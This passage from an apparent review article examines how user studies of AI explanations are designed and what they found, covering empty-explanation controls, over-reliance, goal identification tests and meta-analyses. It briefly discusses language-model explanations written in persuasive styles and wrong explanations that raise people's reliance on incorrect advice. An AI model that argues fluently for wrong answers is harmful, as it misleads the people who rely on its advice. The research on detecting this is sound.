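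Poorly chosen test cases can make any of these measures useless. Suppose passengers watch 100 recorded scenes and predict whether the driverless taxi will brake, and it brakes in five of them. Someone who always answers "no" scores 95% without reading any explanation. With 50 scenes of each kind, the same strategy scores 50%. The explanation also must not contain the answer. If the dashboard announces that the taxi is about to brake, passengers can correctly predict what it will do next just by repeating the message.

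In 2020, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that tests in which people predicted an AI's output did not predict how well people made decisions with its help. A company that wants better decisions should therefore test the decisions people make with the AI. It can also record how long people take, though Gyevnar and Towers warn that response times are very noisy. Asking people what they relied on can help explain the results. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, recorded whether participants found the explanation, the underlying evidence or their own knowledge useful.

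### Controls and confidence

One control group should see the system's output with no explanation. Another should see an empty explanation, which looks like a real one but contains no information. For the taxi, it might be "The car braked because its software determined that braking was necessary."

The second group matters because people can respond to a reason even when it tells them nothing. In 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues had researchers ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the researchers had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, 94% if the researcher said they were in a hurry, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies". For twenty pages, the empty reason made no difference. Malin Eiband and colleagues reported in 2019 that empty explanations of an app's recommendations produced about as much trust as real ones. If passengers who read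 the taxi's empty message do as well as those who read the real one, the content of the real message did not help them.

Researchers also need to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer it accompanies. To do this, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles in which a grid of shapes has a missing panel. Participants first answered alone. They could then change their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing an explanation.

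| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The 12-point gain came entirely from the answer, and the explanation raised only people's confidence. If the researchers had shown the two together, they could have credited the explanation with part of the gain. The added confidence can do harm in practice, because people who are wrongly confident have no reason to check an answer or ask a colleague, as they might if they were unsure.

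### Naming an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether explanations let people work out what a trained agent is trying to achieve. They used Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots, avoids ghosts, and can eat the ghosts for a short time after swallowing an energy pill. They trained four agents, each with a different reward:

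- eat dots, with 1 point for each dot;
- eat energy pills and ghosts, with 1 point for each;
- survive, with half a point for each time step;
- lose a life, with half a point deducted for each time step, so that the agent does best by dying quickly.

One hundred people recruited online saw moments from the game with an explanation of what the agent was doing. They picked its goal from the list and rated their confidence. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, giving 400 answers per kind. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

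| Explanation | Correct | Correct when confident | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

With 400 independent answers, the standard error for pure guessing is

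√(0.25 × 0.75 / 400) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points, so guessing would usually give a score between 21% and 29%. The scores for the next-action descriptions and the saliency maps fall within that range. The video's score is about 13 standard errors above chance and the reward forecast's is about 4.6. The answers were not fully independent, since each person gave four for each kind of explanation. If those four had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be 2.7 points, which would not change which scores stand out.

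Individual results follow the same pattern. With the video, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of the four questions right. With the other explanations, between five and nine did. About five would do so by guessing.

The reward forecast did better than chance mostly because people identified one goal, "lose a life", 50.5% of the time. They averaged about 30% on the other three. "Lose a life" was the only goal with negative rewards, so anyone who noticed a minus sign could pick it without understanding the rest of the forecast. To tell the other goals apart, people had to work out which one would produce rewards of a given size and frequency, and few managed it. An engineer whose agents all earn positive rewards should therefore expect the method to help much less than it did here, where overall accuracy was 34.9%.

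A similar problem affects the descriptions of the next action. People who read them correctly identified "survive" 46.5% of the time, but they chose "survive" for 36% of all questions, so they would have been right about 36% of the time for that goal even if the descriptions had told them nothing. With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, when the agent was trying to lose a life, people most often said it was eating dots.

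Participants' ratings alone would have misled the researchers. Participants felt they understood the next-action descriptions almost as well as the videos, although they did little better than chance with the descriptions. They gave the reward forecast the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding, although it had the second-highest accuracy. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between individuals' accuracy and how well they felt they understood an explanation or how easy they found the task. People were confident or very confident in 55% of their answers about next-action descriptions, but only 28% of those answers were right.

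The study has no control group without an explanation, so it compares each method only with guessing. This matters most for the video of the agent playing, because a random clip might have revealed the goal just as well as one the software selected for its similarity. Some participants also said the task or the explanations confused them. Towers and colleagues would add attention checks and ask more questions per method if they repeated the study.

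### Explaining a team of learning agents

Explanations are harder to build and test when several robots work together, each with its own policy and a view of only its immediate surroundings. No single robot's record shows how the team divided the work. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) combine the records into a diagram in which each node is a task, labelled with the robots that did it. An arrow leads from one task to the next when a robot did them in that order. If no chain of arrows connects two tasks, the records don't show which came first.

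The software uses diagrams from many simulated runs to answer questions such as "When do robots 2 and 4 do task C?" It uses "must" for firm conditions and "may" for uncertain ones. For instance, it could answer that the robots must have completed task A and may need to have completed task B.

The researchers compared their method with an earlier one for single agents, which they applied to each robot separately. In a study with 20 people, participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the team diagrams and 3.1 with separate graphs for each robot. In a second study, with 21 people, participants also made significantly better predictions about the robots when given the new method's answers to "when", "why not" and "what next" questions.

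The ratings agreed with performance only in the second study, where participants rated the new explanations higher on all seven scales, including understanding and trust. In the first study, participants rated the team diagrams higher only for completeness, even though the researchers had told them their scores before asking for ratings. Boggess and colleagues suspect that participants were more used to the flowchart style of the older graphs.

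The older method leaves out uncertain conditions and leaves users to work out how the robots cooperate, so the result mainly confirms that people predict better when they have the relevant information. The study had no comparison group without explanations. The researchers recruited participants through university mailing lists and showed them answers about only four robots and four tasks. In a larger simulated warehouse with 19 tasks, the software's answers to "when" questions contained 153 conditions, all of them uncertain. The older method's answers contained 267, and both are too long for an operator to use.

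### DARPA's user studies

DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ended in 2021, was an early attempt to run such tests on a large scale. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek, who took over the programme from Gunning, counts about 12,700 participants. Some 10,800 worked through a study on their own, for example on a crowdsourcing site, and researchers guided the other 1,900. DARPA had planned to test its research teams on shared problems but let them study different ones, so the results do not show which team's explanations worked best.

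Turek reports that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting them could worsen performance. They were most helpful in unusual cases and when the AI was wrong. People also trusted a self-driving system more when they could give it verbal advice than when it only explained itself. Turek's summary does not give the size of these effects.

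Researchers should state exactly what they measured. In one of the studies, a team from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare showed radiologists examples that explained how software recognised a collapsed lung in an X-ray. The radiologists could predict the software's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. Knowing what the software will answer may help a radiologist decide when to overrule it, but only a separate test of diagnoses could confirm that.

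### How explanations increase over-reliance

An explanation can improve people's average accuracy just by making them accept a system's advice more often. Suppose it makes them accept yes-or-no advice 5 percentage points more often, whether or not the advice is right. If the advice is right 80% of the time, their accuracy rises by 4 points from accepting more correct advice and falls by 1 from accepting more wrong advice, for a net gain of 3 points. If the advice is right 40% of the time, their accuracy falls by 1 point overall. In both cases, the explanation hasn't helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice, so researchers have to report separately how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice, as the studies of operator displays did.

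Several recent experiments found that explanations made people agree with advice more often but did not improve their judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers caution against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

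Language models may strengthen this effect because they can argue fluently for any answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

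People who read neutral explanations followed the predictions significantly more often than people who read none (p = 0.03), but the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because, in the groups with explanations, people's reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on correct ones. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down without making them follow the predictions more often, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. The experiment had no group with an empty explanation, so some of the extra agreement may have come from showing people any text at all.

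*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports that greater perceived understanding and trust partly explained why people over-relied on a system that came with explanations. People with a more accurate understanding of which features mattered performed better. An explanation could therefore score well on a questionnaire about perceived understanding while making people less careful.

Wrong explanations can harm people's performance even after they stop using the system. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), 160 people worked with an AI that sometimes gave a wrong explanation for correct advice. They picked up faulty reasoning from the explanations and later did worse at the task on their own. A test that only counts correct decisions would miss this if people did well by following the advice, so researchers should also test people afterwards without the AI.

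### When explanations help people catch errors

People are more likely to use an explanation to check an answer when checking is much easier than solving the problem themselves. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's advice. Explanations that marked the AI's route reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, where tracing the route was much quicker than finding one. In easier mazes they made no clear difference. This fits DARPA's finding that a task must be hard enough for an explanation to help.

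Cohen and colleagues found a large benefit on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They split 80 people into four groups and gave each person ten questions with AI answers, six of them right and four wrong. They counted an error as corrected if the person chose the right answer instead of the AI's wrong one.

| What people saw | Correct AI answers accepted | AI errors corrected | Overall accuracy |
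|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people accept more correct answers and correct more errors, as good explanations should. Only the group that saw these explanations scored above 60%, the score anyone could have got by accepting every answer. Even so, they left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

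Explanations by a language model had no such benefit when Cohen and colleagues tested them on the visual puzzles with 100 new participants. People who read them corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. The difference was not statistically significant, and the answers came from different AI systems. The type of task probably matters because readers can check a verbal argument against the text of an LSAT question line by line, but to check a verbal description of a pattern they must solve much of the puzzle again. Each group had only 20 people, so both results need repeating.

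Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes this approach from explaining the system. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that do this, such as making people decide for themselves before showing them the AI's advice. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. However, people gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so a company that chose its design by user satisfaction would have rejected them.

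Giving people something to check advice against also helps. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had more to gain from checking it. In one study, explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, while links to sources helped them reject wrong ones. For the person approving payments, a link to the original purchase order may therefore be more useful than a paragraph explaining why the payment is legitimate.

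An explanation can also describe the system's limits rather than justify a particular answer. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) found a benefit from telling people where an AI performs badly. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which experts could make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who first learned about the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and then delegated more often and more effectively.

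### What the meta-analyses found

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined experiments from 27 articles, with 7,706 participants in total, to compare people who received explanations alongside AI advice to people who received only the advice. Explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who received explanations would be more accurate about 52.5% of the time.

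The real benefit may be even smaller. The effect was 0.05, not statistically different from zero, in the studies with the least risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the most. It did not differ significantly between explanations that listed important features, gave similar examples or described counterfactuals. These averages can hide large effects in particular tasks, and Haag included only tasks in which people choose between categories.

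An effect of 0.09 is also too small for most experiments to detect. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 1,900 people in each to have an 80% chance of finding it. Marusich and colleagues had 80 people for each style of explanation, so they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.44 or larger. They found no significant difference in accuracy, which is compatible with a small benefit or a small harm.

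Research on generative AI gives a more favourable result than Haag's, but it is weaker evidence about explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find 420 papers and combine their results. People working with AI did better than people alone, and the gain was larger in studies where the AI explained itself (p = 0.002). However, the studies with explanations may also have used better AI systems or different tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe the comparison as exploratory. Haag's result comes from comparing people who received AI advice with explanations and people who received it without them.

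Explanations may work better when people find out whether their decisions were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies to test whether people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone. The combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations when people received explanations but no feedback on their decisions, and better by 0.30 when they received both, although the uncertainty range for the improvement included zero. Feedback would let people learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers.

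That conclusion comes from comparing different studies, since none of the 74 varied feedback within a single experiment. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they were right, and explanations still did not make them significantly more accurate. Twenty decisions may be too few to learn from, or fluent explanations may look much the same whether the answer is right or wrong. An experiment that gives feedback to half its participants over several hundred decisions could help distinguish between these possibilities.

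### Ratings, replays, small samples and single sessions

Satisfaction ratings can show whether people would be willing to use an explanation, but not whether it works. Willingness matters because people cannot benefit from a display they have switched off. The study of contrastive answers, for example, measured trust only in systems that were behaving properly.

Most participants in these studies sit at home and look at recorded or invented cases. The larger studies of the Concept-Wrapper Network used recorded driving situations, which can show that people learned to predict the car. But a safety driver has to make the same prediction after hours of uneventful driving, while watching the road and with lives at stake. Online studies could also underestimate a benefit, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers tended to gain less from AI than other participants.

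Researchers can test real operators instead, but usually only a few of them. If six of eight experts prefer a new display, the true share among all such experts could be from about 35% to 97%. Having each expert try both displays on many test cases makes the comparison more precise, but only for those eight people. A small expert study is better for finding serious problems, such as a label that every pilot misreads, than for measuring an average benefit.

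Experiments also contain far more errors than most operators will meet. Cohen and colleagues made the AI wrong in 40% of cases to measure how people respond. If a deployed system is wrong in 1% of cases, someone who makes 200 decisions will see about two errors, and may have stopped checking before the first. Airports face the same problem with luggage scanners, and some insert images of fake weapons into real X-rays to see whether staff notice. A company could similarly mix known bad invoices into the approval queue, provided its software blocks the payments.

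Finally, the typical study in Berger's re-analysis had one session with about 30 decisions and no practice. Over several weeks, people might learn to use an explanation well or stop reading it, and Turek notes that measurements can change over time. The taxi company could give half its safety drivers the new dashboard messages for two months and test all the drivers' predictions in the first week and the last. It should then test everyone without the messages. If the drivers who had the messages still predict the braking better than the others, they have learned how the taxi behaves, but if they do worse, they have come to depend on the messages.
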